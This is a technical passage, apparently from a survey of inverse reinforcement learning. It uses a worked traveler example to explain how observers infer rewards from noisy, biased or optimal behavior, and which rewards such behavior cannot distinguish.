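An observer must also decide how much the demonstrator cares about the future. Rust estimated his model twice, once with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and once with a factor of 0, which describes a manager who ignores everything after the current month. Both times he assumed that running costs rise linearly with mileage. At the average replacement price of $8,062, the far-sighted estimates imply that the monthly running cost rises by about $2 for every 5,000 miles, and the short-sighted estimates imply about $78. The second figure is larger because a manager who considers only the current month needs a large immediate saving to justify replacing an engine, whereas a far-sighted manager also counts the small savings in later years.

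The far-sighted version fit the data better, with a log-likelihood of −300.3 against −306.6 (closer to zero is better), and Rust rejected the hypothesis that Zurcher was short-sighted. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) replicated Rust's 12 estimates and six main tests of this question, after resolving discrepancies in how different archives had processed the data.

However, the result depends on assuming that costs are linear in mileage. When Rust let costs follow a cubic curve, the short-sighted version fit very slightly better. When he let the cost at each mileage take any value, the two versions had the same log-likelihood, −261.6, because some cost curve reproduces Zurcher's replacement rates under either discount factor. Zurcher's decisions are therefore evidence of foresight only if we already know something about the shape of his costs.

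For this reason, economists often assume a discount factor instead of estimating it. Alternatively, they can place extra restrictions on the rewards. According to Rust's survey, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that certain restrictions are enough to determine the discount factor, as long as the demonstrator's beliefs about what will happen next are correct.

### Noise as error

In 2007 the machine learning researchers Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the demonstrator acts. The update requires the probability of each action under each reward function, which they calculated with the Boltzmann-rational model. This model has the same form as the logit formula but scores actions with the ordinary optimal Q-value, *Q*\*. According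 to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the difference is one of interpretation, with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treating a less valuable choice as an error in optimization and Rust treating it as the best choice given something the observer can't see.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational traveler with β = 1 goes long on 65 of 100 trips, and an observer is deciding whether the exits give a reward of 1.8 or 1.2. If they give 1.8, going long is 0.62 better than going short, so the traveler goes long with probability 0.650. If they give 1.2, going long is only 0.08 better, and the probability is 0.520. The 100 trips are about 30 times as likely under 1.8 as under 1.2, so an observer who initially considered the two rewards equally likely would now strongly favor 1.8. The observer can also rule out a reward of 1,000, because the traveler would then almost never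 go short.

Ramachandran and Amir also found a connection to Ng and Russell's program for choosing a single reward, which uses a margin and a penalty on large rewards. According to the survey, that program gives the most probable reward for an observer whose starting beliefs about the reward follow a Laplace distribution, which is heavily concentrated around zero. Using the penalty therefore amounts to assuming that most things don't matter to the demonstrator.

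### Deriving the maximum causal entropy model

Brian Ziebart and coauthors took another approach in 2008, in a study of how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose their routes. The researchers described each route by features, which are measurable quantities such as its length. Many policies reproduce the average features of the drivers' routes, so the researchers needed a rule to choose among them. They used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes had set out in 1957. They chose the most random policy that matched the data, because choosing any other would mean assuming something that the data don't support.

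Their 2008 version measured the randomness of whole trips, which causes problems when the environment is itself random. Suppose a lottery, not the traveler, decides which of the three exits she takes. The 2008 measure would still favor the long road because its trips vary more, although she has no choice to make there. The survey describes the result as a bias toward risk-seeking. In 2010 Ziebart and coauthors replaced this measure with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices, so it would not favor the long road for having three exits. The two versions give the same results when the environment isn't random.

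The 2010 model starts from the constraint that the policy's expected features match the observed average, which we can call $\bar f$. Attaching a weight θ to each feature turns the constrained problem into the maximization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]+\theta\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\bar f\Big).$$

The term $\theta\cdot\bar f$ doesn't depend on the policy, so we can drop it. This leaves the discounted sum of θ · *f* plus entropy, which is the MCE objective with a reward of θ · *f* and α = 1. The weights θ that make the policy match the data are therefore also the weights of the reward function.

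To find the best policy, consider one state and let *Q*(*a*) be the value of each action, including everything that follows. The agent chooses probabilities *p*(*a*) that maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a)-\alpha\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a p(a)=1.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each *p*(*a*) equal to a common constant η gives *Q*(*a*) − α log *p*(*a*) − α = η. Each *p*(*a*) is therefore proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/α), which is the logit formula again. Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives the value of the state:

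$$V=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\alpha\big).$$

Using this value for every possible next state gives the equation for the soft Q-value again, which researchers call the soft Bellman equation.

At the traveler's second state, the best policy chooses each of the three exits with equal probability. This distribution has an entropy of ln 3, so the state is worth 1.8 + ln 3, the same as when she could pick the best of three shocks.

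The observer still has to find θ. The usual algorithm guesses a value, solves the soft Bellman equation, calculates the features of the resulting policy and adjusts θ to reduce the mismatch with the data. This also maximizes the probability of the observed choices, because the slope of the log-likelihood is that mismatch. Like Rust's method, the algorithm solves a full decision problem for every candidate reward. Researchers have since scaled such calculations to much larger problems. The survey reports that in 2024 a team working on Google Maps inferred route preferences with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

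### Boltzmann and MCE travelers compared

With β = α = 1, the Boltzmann-rational traveler goes long with probability 0.650 and the MCE traveler with probability 0.833. Their rewards are identical. The whole difference comes from the three exits, which add 0.9 × ln 3, or about 0.99, to the value of going long for the MCE traveler and nothing for the other. Changing the exits shows how far apart the models can be:

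| Exits at the second state | Boltzmann: probability of "long" | MCE: probability of "long" |
|---|---|---|
| One, giving 1.8 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Three, giving 1.8 each | 0.650 | 0.833 |
| Thirty, giving 1.8 each | 0.650 | 0.975 |
| Three, giving 1.0 each | 0.475 | 0.709 |

In the last row, going long earns a discounted reward of 0.9 and going short earns 1. The Boltzmann-rational traveler goes short slightly more often, while the MCE traveler goes long on most trips. A Boltzmann-rational agent's most frequent action in a state is always the one with the highest *Q*\*, but an MCE agent's may not be. An observer who mixes up the two models can therefore be wrong about which route has the higher discounted reward.

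The survey argues for MCE partly because Boltzmann rationality can make a poor route more likely than each of several better ones. In the original example, the Boltzmann-rational traveler takes the short route on 35% of trips and each long route on about 22%, although every long route is worth more. The MCE traveler takes the short route on 17% of trips and each long route on 28%. This is a good reason to prefer MCE if people compare whole routes. But MCE's predictions depend on how the observer counts actions. If the thirty exits are adjacent doors to the same parking lot, few people would find the long road more attractive because of them, but an observer who counts each door as a separate action will predict that people do.

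### One policy with two explanations

Rust's model and the MCE model give the traveler the same probability, 0.833. Kang proves that the two models have the same soft Q-values and the same policy for every reward function if the shocks are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy weight α is 1. The models then also produce the same distribution of observed trips, so observing more trips can't distinguish them. Changing the mean of the shocks shifts all the values by a constant but leaves the policy unchanged.

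*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the two models "nearly isomorphic" and attributes the remaining difference to what they assume about the agent. Rust's agent never randomizes, and the entropy term in the MCE objective equals the average benefit that his agent gets from choosing after seeing the shocks. An MCE agent has a direct preference for varying its actions. The survey says it is unclear, from an economist's point of view, why anyone would have this preference. It mentions one possible reason, from Matejka and McKay (2015), where entropy measures the cost of gathering information about the options, but that result covers a single decision, not a sequence. Ziebart's derivation doesn't require the preference, because it uses entropy to keep the observer from making unsupported assumptions.

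The explanation matters to anyone who wants to help the traveler. Suppose a friend makes her always take the long road. If she is Boltzmann-rational, taking the short road was a mistake, and the friend makes her better off by an average of 0.35 × 0.62, or about 0.22, per trip. If she is Rust's traveler, she took the short road only on days when something unseen made it the better choice, and the friend makes her worse off by about 0.18 per trip. The friend can't tell which model is right by watching the junction more closely, because either model can match any frequency of choices there with a suitable reward.

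## 2016 to 2021: biased agents read as if they were rational

The noisy models differ in how they explain the variation in the traveler's choices, but in all of them her choices scatter around values that she has calculated correctly. Many human mistakes, however, consistently go in one direction. A person may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and an observer who allows only for random mistakes will conclude that she prefers to smoke. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers simulated agents with such biases and measured how wrong an observer would be about what the agents wanted.

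### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave the example of the smoker and built an inference method for agents with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward that is *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets the strength of the bias. This discount is steep at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer, which never happens with a constant discount factor. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when day 30 comes, it takes the $100.

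Suppose the traveler discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1. One step before the junction, going short is worth 1/2 = 0.5 to her and the exits are worth 1.8/3 = 0.6, so she plans to take the long road. At the junction, going short is worth 1 and the exits are worth 1.8/2 = 0.9, so she changes her mind. If her choices are also noisy, with β = 1, she goes long on 47.5% of trips. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the exits give a reward of 1.0 and that the short route is better, and observing more trips would not expose the mistake.

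A naive hyperbolic discounter plans as if its later self will weigh rewards as it does now, while a sophisticated one predicts its later choices correctly. Evans and colleagues describe two people looking for lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut store and she gives in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer path that avoids the store. Alice's path is suboptimal whichever place she prefers, because she doesn't reach the cafe and another branch of the donut store is closer to where she starts.

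The method extends Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning by inferring beliefs, type of discounting, *k* and noise level jointly with rewards. In one test, an agent ate donuts on two trips and took Beth's detour to the cafe on a third. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without hyperbolic discounting gave donuts the higher probability and could account for the detour only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues interpret this majority as agreement with their model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. The test also compares the model only with human intuition, because the agent in the pictures had no preference that anyone could check.

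False beliefs make the inference harder. If a noodle shop on Beth's path was closed, she may have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. People who knew nothing else about the agent suggested explanations like this one more often than they suggested temptation. A richer behavior model therefore gives the observer more explanations to choose from, and a few trips may not be enough to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, later showed that the behavior of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

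More recent work models where false beliefs come from. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) describes agents that act well on memories that decay, like someone who looks for a phone in the wrong rooms. In simulations of a maze task, the researchers could estimate an agent's memory limit from fewer than 100 steps, but their observer was given the workings of the maze and the form of the forgetting, and had to estimate only its strength.

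### Why the observer has to assume something

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who doesn't know a person's biases can't learn both the behavior model and the reward from behavior alone. For any policy and any reward function, some behavior model turns that reward into that policy. A traveler who always goes long may like the exits and plan well. Or she may hate the exits and pick the worst action every time, or want nothing and go long by reflex. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there.

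Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates both the behavior model and the reward. Turning the first explanation of the traveler into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planning, so the two programs are almost equally long. The reflex explanation needs little more than a description of the policy, which every correct explanation must contain anyway. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

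They also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the reflex, because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This is a conjecture, and all of their results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. But the minus signs alone show that the observer needs some assumption about how people plan or what they want, and can't get it from the behavior.

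### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make only weak assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and trained a neural network to imitate that planning. To rule out the reversed explanations, they needed one more assumption. One of their algorithms used tasks whose rewards the observer already knew. The other assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, and trained the network on simulated optimal agents before fitting it to the demonstrator.

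They tested both algorithms on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. The 12 simulated demonstrators included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, agents that looked only a few steps ahead, and agents that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each algorithm received 8,000 policies. The score was the true reward that an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

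| What the observer assumed | Average score over 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Rewards are known for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4% |

Assuming optimality worked well for most biased demonstrators whose moves had no noise, because they usually still reached the best square and the observer only had to identify that square. It failed when the moves were noisy, scoring 8.5% on the plain Boltzmann-rational agent.

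Learning the bias required a network that planned only approximately, which lowered its scores. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the two learning algorithms scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss dwarfs the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages suggest that the two are closer in size, since the loss was about 10 or 11 points and learning gained 7 to 10 points over the Boltzmann assumption. The exact planner was also fragile, averaging only 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators because it assumed that they made no random errors.

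Another test by Shah and colleagues illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. When they fitted the planner and the rewards together without first training the network on optimal agents, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet for an optimal demonstrator, this version predicted moves in new grids with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training. An observer who chose between the versions by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the one with nearly worthless rewards.

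### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Because the neural planner made errors of its own, these scores don't isolate the effect of a wrong behavior model. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, removed the planner's errors by using problems small enough for exact calculation. They started from the Bellman equation, which is the equation for *Q*\* written for states instead of actions,

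$$V(s)=\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\Big],$$

and produced each bias by changing one part of it.

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average over actions, weighted by exp(β × value), replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The agent raises each transition probability to a power *n* and rescales; a large *n* makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
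| Optimism or pessimism | The agent multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value) and rescales; a negative ω gives pessimism |
| Prospect bias | A gain *r* counts as log(1 + *r*) and a loss as −*c* log(1 + \|*r*\|), so a large *c* means strong loss aversion |
| Extremal | The agent cares about the best moment of an experience more than the total |
| Myopic discounting | γ is lower than the true discount factor |
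| Myopic planning | The agent looks only *h* steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The agent divides the reward plus the next state's value *V* by 1 + *kV* |

Unlike the usual Boltzmann-rational agent, the one here takes its own later mistakes into account.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Each action led to one of two next states. Three of the states gave a reward when the agent left them, and each reward could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each candidate. The score was the log loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the observer finally assigned to the true reward. An observer who considers all 64 equally likely has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16. The loss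 is 0 for an observer who is certain of the true reward, and it can be arbitrarily large for one who is confident in a wrong reward.

### When a bias reveals more than optimal behavior

In the first set of tests, the observer knew the agent's bias exactly. With 30 steps of behavior, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than optimal behavior, although Chan and colleagues had expected optimal agents to be the easiest to learn from. With each bias at its best setting, optimism (ω = 3.16) gave the lowest loss, followed by illusion of control (*n* = 0.1) and Boltzmann noise (β = 10). Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

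A bias helps an observer infer the reward when it makes behavior depend more on the reward. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the traveler's exits give 1.8 or 2.5. An optimal traveler goes long in both cases, so her choice doesn't distinguish them. A hyperbolic traveler with *k* = 1 and no noise goes long only if the exits give more than 2, so a single trip shows which value is right. But if the candidates are 1.0 and 1.8, the hyperbolic traveler goes short for both, while the optimal traveler goes short for 1.0 and long for 1.8. In this example the bias only moves the point at which behavior changes, and whether that helps depends on which rewards the observer needs to tell apart.

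Chan and colleagues proved that the difference can be as large as possible. In one construction, the same action is optimal under every candidate reward, so optimal behavior carries no information about the reward. An irrational agent designed to follow a different policy for each candidate reveals the reward completely, though they admit that this agent is contrived. Their second construction uses ordinary Boltzmann noise and a choice between two actions, one worth a positive amount θ and the other worth 0. An optimal agent always takes the first, whatever θ is, but θ can be identified from how often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action. As with Rust's shocks, this helps in practice only if the agent takes the worse action often enough to be counted.

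The same effect appeared in a simulation of a car merging between two others. The driver's reward function put one of four possible weights on maintaining speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, nearly equal to the 1.386 (ln 4) of an observer who had seen nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the weight on speed was large enough, and the log loss fell to 0.690. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, though they had not tested this with real people.

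### When the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality anyway

In the second set of tests, the observer assumed every agent was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, whatever its real bias. In the random problems, the harm from this mistake was much larger than the differences between biases when the observer knew each agent's bias. In some cases, the observer would have had a lower log loss if it had kept its prior, the probabilities it held before seeing any behavior.

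The hyperbolic traveler shows how evidence can leave an observer worse off. Suppose the observer initially considers exits of 1.8 and 1.0 equally likely, which gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The traveler's exits give 1.8, and the traveler makes 48 long trips out of 100. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 expects about 65 long trips if the exits give 1.8 and about 48 if they give 1.0. The data are therefore about 420 times as likely under the wrong reward, so the log loss rises to about 6, and more trips would raise it further.

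How strongly the observer is misled also depends on the assumed value of β. At β = 10, the observer expects a traveler whose exits give 1.8 to go short only once in about 500 trips. A single short trip then favors the wrong reward by about 360 to 1, nearly as much as the 100 trips did at β = 1. The large errors that Chan and colleagues report therefore come partly from the assumption that mistakes are rare. Assuming more noise would slow both learning from a biased agent and being misled by it.

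Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 5 × 5 grid that has two rewards and some holes. The agent's moves go astray 20% of the time, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. An agent that plans at most four steps ahead heads for the reward at the bottom of the grid because the one at the top is too far away for it to consider. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take the same path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore concludes that the agent compared the two rewards and found them similar, even though its path gives no information about the top reward.

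An observer who knew the bias only roughly could often avoid most of the damage. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited planning horizon, was also less harmful than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

The traveler shows why this holds in many cases but not all. Her true *k* is 1 and her true exits are 1.8. An observer who ignores the bias infers exits of 1.0. One who assumes *k* = 0.5 infers 1.35, which is closer to the true value. One who assumes *k* = 2 infers 2.7, which is further from it than 1.0, but at least ranks the long road first. From 2022, theorists studied when a small error in the behavior model guarantees a small error in the reward, and in 2024 they examined slightly wrong discount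 factors.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

An observer can also be wrong about what the demonstrator could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

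To measure such errors, they simulated people demonstrating paths through four 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava. Each person chose the best path from a limited set. The robot inferred from that choice how much the person cared about avoiding lava and finishing quickly, but it might assume a different set of paths. Regret was the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one. The median regret was 0 for every type of error, since most mistakes were too small to change what the robot did.

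The averages differed more. If the best path was in both sets, the average regret was 0.04 when the robot's set left out some of the person's options and −0.04 when it contained extra ones. A negative regret means the mistake helped. The two figures are equal and opposite because swapping the two sets turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same path from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

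The worst errors occurred when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could take the best path and also left out paths that the person did have. The average regret was then 2.059, though a few extreme cases raised it, the largest being 24.7. In one case, the person had two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Among the paths the robot considered, that one was the longest and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths and lava.

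The traveler can be misread in a similar way. Suppose the long road is closed, so she can only take the short road or stay home. Taking the short road shows that she prefers it to staying home. But an observer who thinks the long road was open, and never considers staying home, would treat the same choice as evidence against the exits. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, so that the observer is less likely to leave out one the person had. They drew most of the option sets at random, so their averages don't show how often people and robots would disagree in these ways. In their one test with a realistic bias, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

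### Learning from behavior with known rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids specifying a behavior model by training a neural network to predict rewards from behavior, using many examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it. The behavior can be biased in any way and needn't be an attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm only reached toward where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

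On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method scored close to the maximum for every demonstrator after training on 5,000 policy-reward pairs. It matched or beat the earlier algorithm that also used known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues think it does better because it skips learning an approximate planner and then working backward through it.

The method needs a lot of labeled data for harder tasks. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards. The table shows how much of the distance to the goal the robot closed, on average, when the demonstrations circled a wrong position.

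| Training data | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labeled states each | 50% | 2% |
| 1,280 tasks, 100 labeled states each | 86% | 61% |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labeled states each | 93% | 78% |
| True rewards | 96% | 90% |

When the labeled states didn't cover everything a robot might try, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks, and the robot pursued those instead of the goal.

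Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and an ideal learner, the predicted reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behavior, weighted by their probability. This is the best available guess, but it doesn't remove ambiguity. If half of the travelers who always go long have exits worth 1.2 and the other half have exits worth 5, the network will predict 3.1 for all of them. The guarantee also holds only if new demonstrators behave like those in the training data, so a network trained on hyperbolic travelers would predict the wrong rewards for patient ones.

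The assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary is now in the reward labels. These labels are correct in a simulation, where researchers choose the rewards, but for people, someone has to find out what they want before training can begin. Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because an experimenter's assumptions about bias could distort any rewards collected from people, including self-reported ones. For example, the hyperbolic traveler may well say she prefers the short route if someone asks her at the junction.

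## 2021 to 2023: exactly which rewards the three models cannot tell apart

Chan and colleagues gave their simulated observer only 64 candidate rewards. If every possible reward were a candidate, many would fit the behavior equally well. Between 2021 and 2023, theorists worked out which rewards fit equally well under each of the three standard models.

### Maximum causal entropy agents

Cao and colleagues found every reward on states and actions that fits a given MCE agent. As with the anchor action earlier, each action's soft Q-value can be written in two ways: as *V*(*s*) + α log π(*a* | *s*), and as *r*(*s*, *a*) plus the discounted soft value of the next state. Setting the two equal gives

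$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The observer knows everything on the right except *V*. Rust's analyst was one number short in every state, and *V*(*s*) is the missing number.

Behavior says nothing about *V*, because any function of states will do. To check this, pick any *V*, define *r* by the formula, and work out the soft value of a state for an agent with this reward. If *V* is the value of whatever comes next, then each action has a soft Q-value of α log π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*), and the state is worth

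$$\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{V(s)}{\alpha}\Big)=V(s)+\alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=V(s),$$

since the probabilities sum to 1. *V* therefore solves the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, because, as Kang shows, putting two different guesses through it always shrinks the gap between them by at least a factor of γ. So *V* really is this agent's value function, and π is its policy.

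The MCE traveler with α = 1 goes long on 83.3% of trips and uses the three exits equally often. Setting *V* to 2.90 at the second state and 2.79 at the junction recovers the original rewards: 1.8 for each exit, 0 for going long and 1 for going short. Lowering *V* at the second state to 1.10 moves the reward from the exits to the junction, so each exit gives 0 and going long immediately gives 1.62. Setting *V* to 0 everywhere makes each reward the logarithm of a choice probability: −0.18 for going long, −1.79 for going short and −1.10 for each exit. All three reward functions predict the same behavior in every state.

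In the last case the traveler has no reason to plan ahead, because the immediate rewards alone explain her choices. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in this way. The assumption doesn't worsen the fit, but it is another way of choosing among rewards that fit the data equally well. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects a reward by least squares, and proves how accurately an observer can estimate that reward from a finite log.

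Subtracting one compatible reward from another cancels the logarithm and leaves *U*(*s*) − γE[*U*(*s′*)], where *U* is the difference between the two value functions. This is potential shaping with Φ = −*U*, averaged over the next state. Two rewards therefore give an MCE agent the same policy exactly when potential shaping turns one into the other.

### Boltzmann-rational agents, and rewards that depend on the next state

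Skalse and colleagues proved a matching result for Boltzmann-rational agents, which earlier work on the problem had not covered. Such an agent's most frequent action in a state is the one with the highest *Q*\*, so comparing every other action with it gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q^{*}(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s,a').$$

The right-hand side is how much the agent loses by taking *a* instead of the best action. As before, adding *V*(*s*) − γE[*V*(*s′*)] to it gives a compatible reward for any *V*. This works because the loss is 0 for the best action, so the best available value in each state is *V*(*s*).

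The two models leave the same amount of freedom in the reward function, but the same behavior implies different rewards under each. Suppose an observer sees the traveler take the long route on 83.3% of trips and knows that the short route gives a reward of 1 and the road gives 0. With α = β = 1, the MCE model implies that each exit gives 1.8, and the Boltzmann model implies 2.9.

These formulas cover rewards on states and actions. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the observer faces a second ambiguity, because only the reward's average over next states affects the policy. Suppose the long road were open on half the days and closed on the others, when it led straight home. A bonus of 1 for finding it open and a penalty of 1 for finding it closed would cancel out, and the traveler would behave as if neither existed. This is an example of next-state redistribution, which is any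 change to the rewards that keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same. It also allows any reward for a transition that never happens, such as taking the short road and arriving at the second state.

In the full theorem, Boltzmann and MCE behavior each identify the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. If rewards depend only on states and actions, redistribution no longer applies, but the shaping term γΦ(*s′*) must be averaged over next states, which makes it specific to one transition function.

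### Noisy behavior fixes the order of all policies

How much this ambiguity matters depends on whether the remaining candidate rewards differ in anything the observer needs, such as how they rank policies. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when a combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other.

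Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling all preserve the ranking of policies. Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, redistribution doesn't change it, and scaling multiplies all the differences by the same positive number. To prove the converse, we can describe each policy by the discounted number of times it is expected to make each transition. Multiplying these totals by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's expected return, so the return is a linear function of the totals. The possible totals form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two policies' totals also belongs to some policy. If two linear functions rank all the points of a convex set the same way, one is a positive multiple *c* of the other plus a constant. So if *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> rank policies the same way, the reward *R*<sub>2</sub> − *cR*<sub>1</sub> gives every policy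 the same return.

Under such a reward, all actions in any state that the agent might reach must have the same value, *W*(*s*), because otherwise some policy would do better by choosing differently there. The expected reward of each action is therefore *W*(*s*) − γE[*W*(*s′*)], which is potential shaping again, up to redistribution. The argument assumes that the agent can reach every state, in which case the starting state does not affect which rewards share an ordering.

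Every reward that fits a noisy agent's behavior therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This meets the stronger of Skalse and Abate's two standards, and they conclude that the ambiguity causes no problems as long as the observer uses the learned reward in the same environment. That is right for choosing actions, but the observer still can't tell whether the traveler likes the road or the exits.

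The observer also learns the scale of the reward if they know β or α. Doubling all the rewards of a Boltzmann-rational traveler with β = 1 would raise her share of long trips from 65% to 78%. If β is unknown, the observer cannot learn the scale, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. Doubling both the rewards and α likewise leaves an MCE agent's policy unchanged. Not knowing the scale doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

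Losing the scale can still leave the observer knowing much less about the rewards. Suppose again that going short gives 1 and the road gives 0, and that the traveler goes long on 65% of trips. The exits then give 2.49 if β is 0.5, 1.8 if β is 1, and 1.46 if β is 2. Any value above 1.11 fits for some β, so the observer learns no more about the exits than from watching an optimal traveler who always goes long. Knowing two of the rewards doesn't prevent this, because the observer can rescale all the rewards and then use potential shaping to bring those two back to 1 and 0.

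### Optimal behavior fixes only the best policies

Optimal agents reveal less, because an observer sees which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. The rewards that share a set of optimal policies differ by what Skalse and Abate call optimality-preserving transformations. *R*<sub>2</sub> is such a transformation of *R*<sub>1</sub> if some function ψ of states satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')\big]\le\psi(s)$$

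for every state and action, with equality exactly when *a* is optimal under *R*<sub>1</sub>. In other words, choose any value for each state, choose rewards that make every optimal action achieve that value, and make all the other actions fall short by any amount.

The proof follows from the Bellman equation. In each state, some action is optimal under *R*<sub>1</sub>, so the maximum of the left-hand side is ψ(*s*). This makes ψ the optimal value function of *R*<sub>2</sub>, and the actions that reach this maximum are optimal under *R*<sub>2</sub>. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of *R*<sub>2</sub> serves as ψ.

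For the traveler, ψ could be 5 at the second state and 4.5 at the junction. The exits then give 5 and the road gives 0, while going short can give anything below 4.5, including −100. The lost information doesn't affect the ranking of policies when the exits tie. It does in the earlier variant, where the exits give 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5, because an optimal traveler never takes the last two. A noisy traveler with β = 1 takes the second exit on 37% of her visits and the third on 14%, so her behavior shows which of the two is better.

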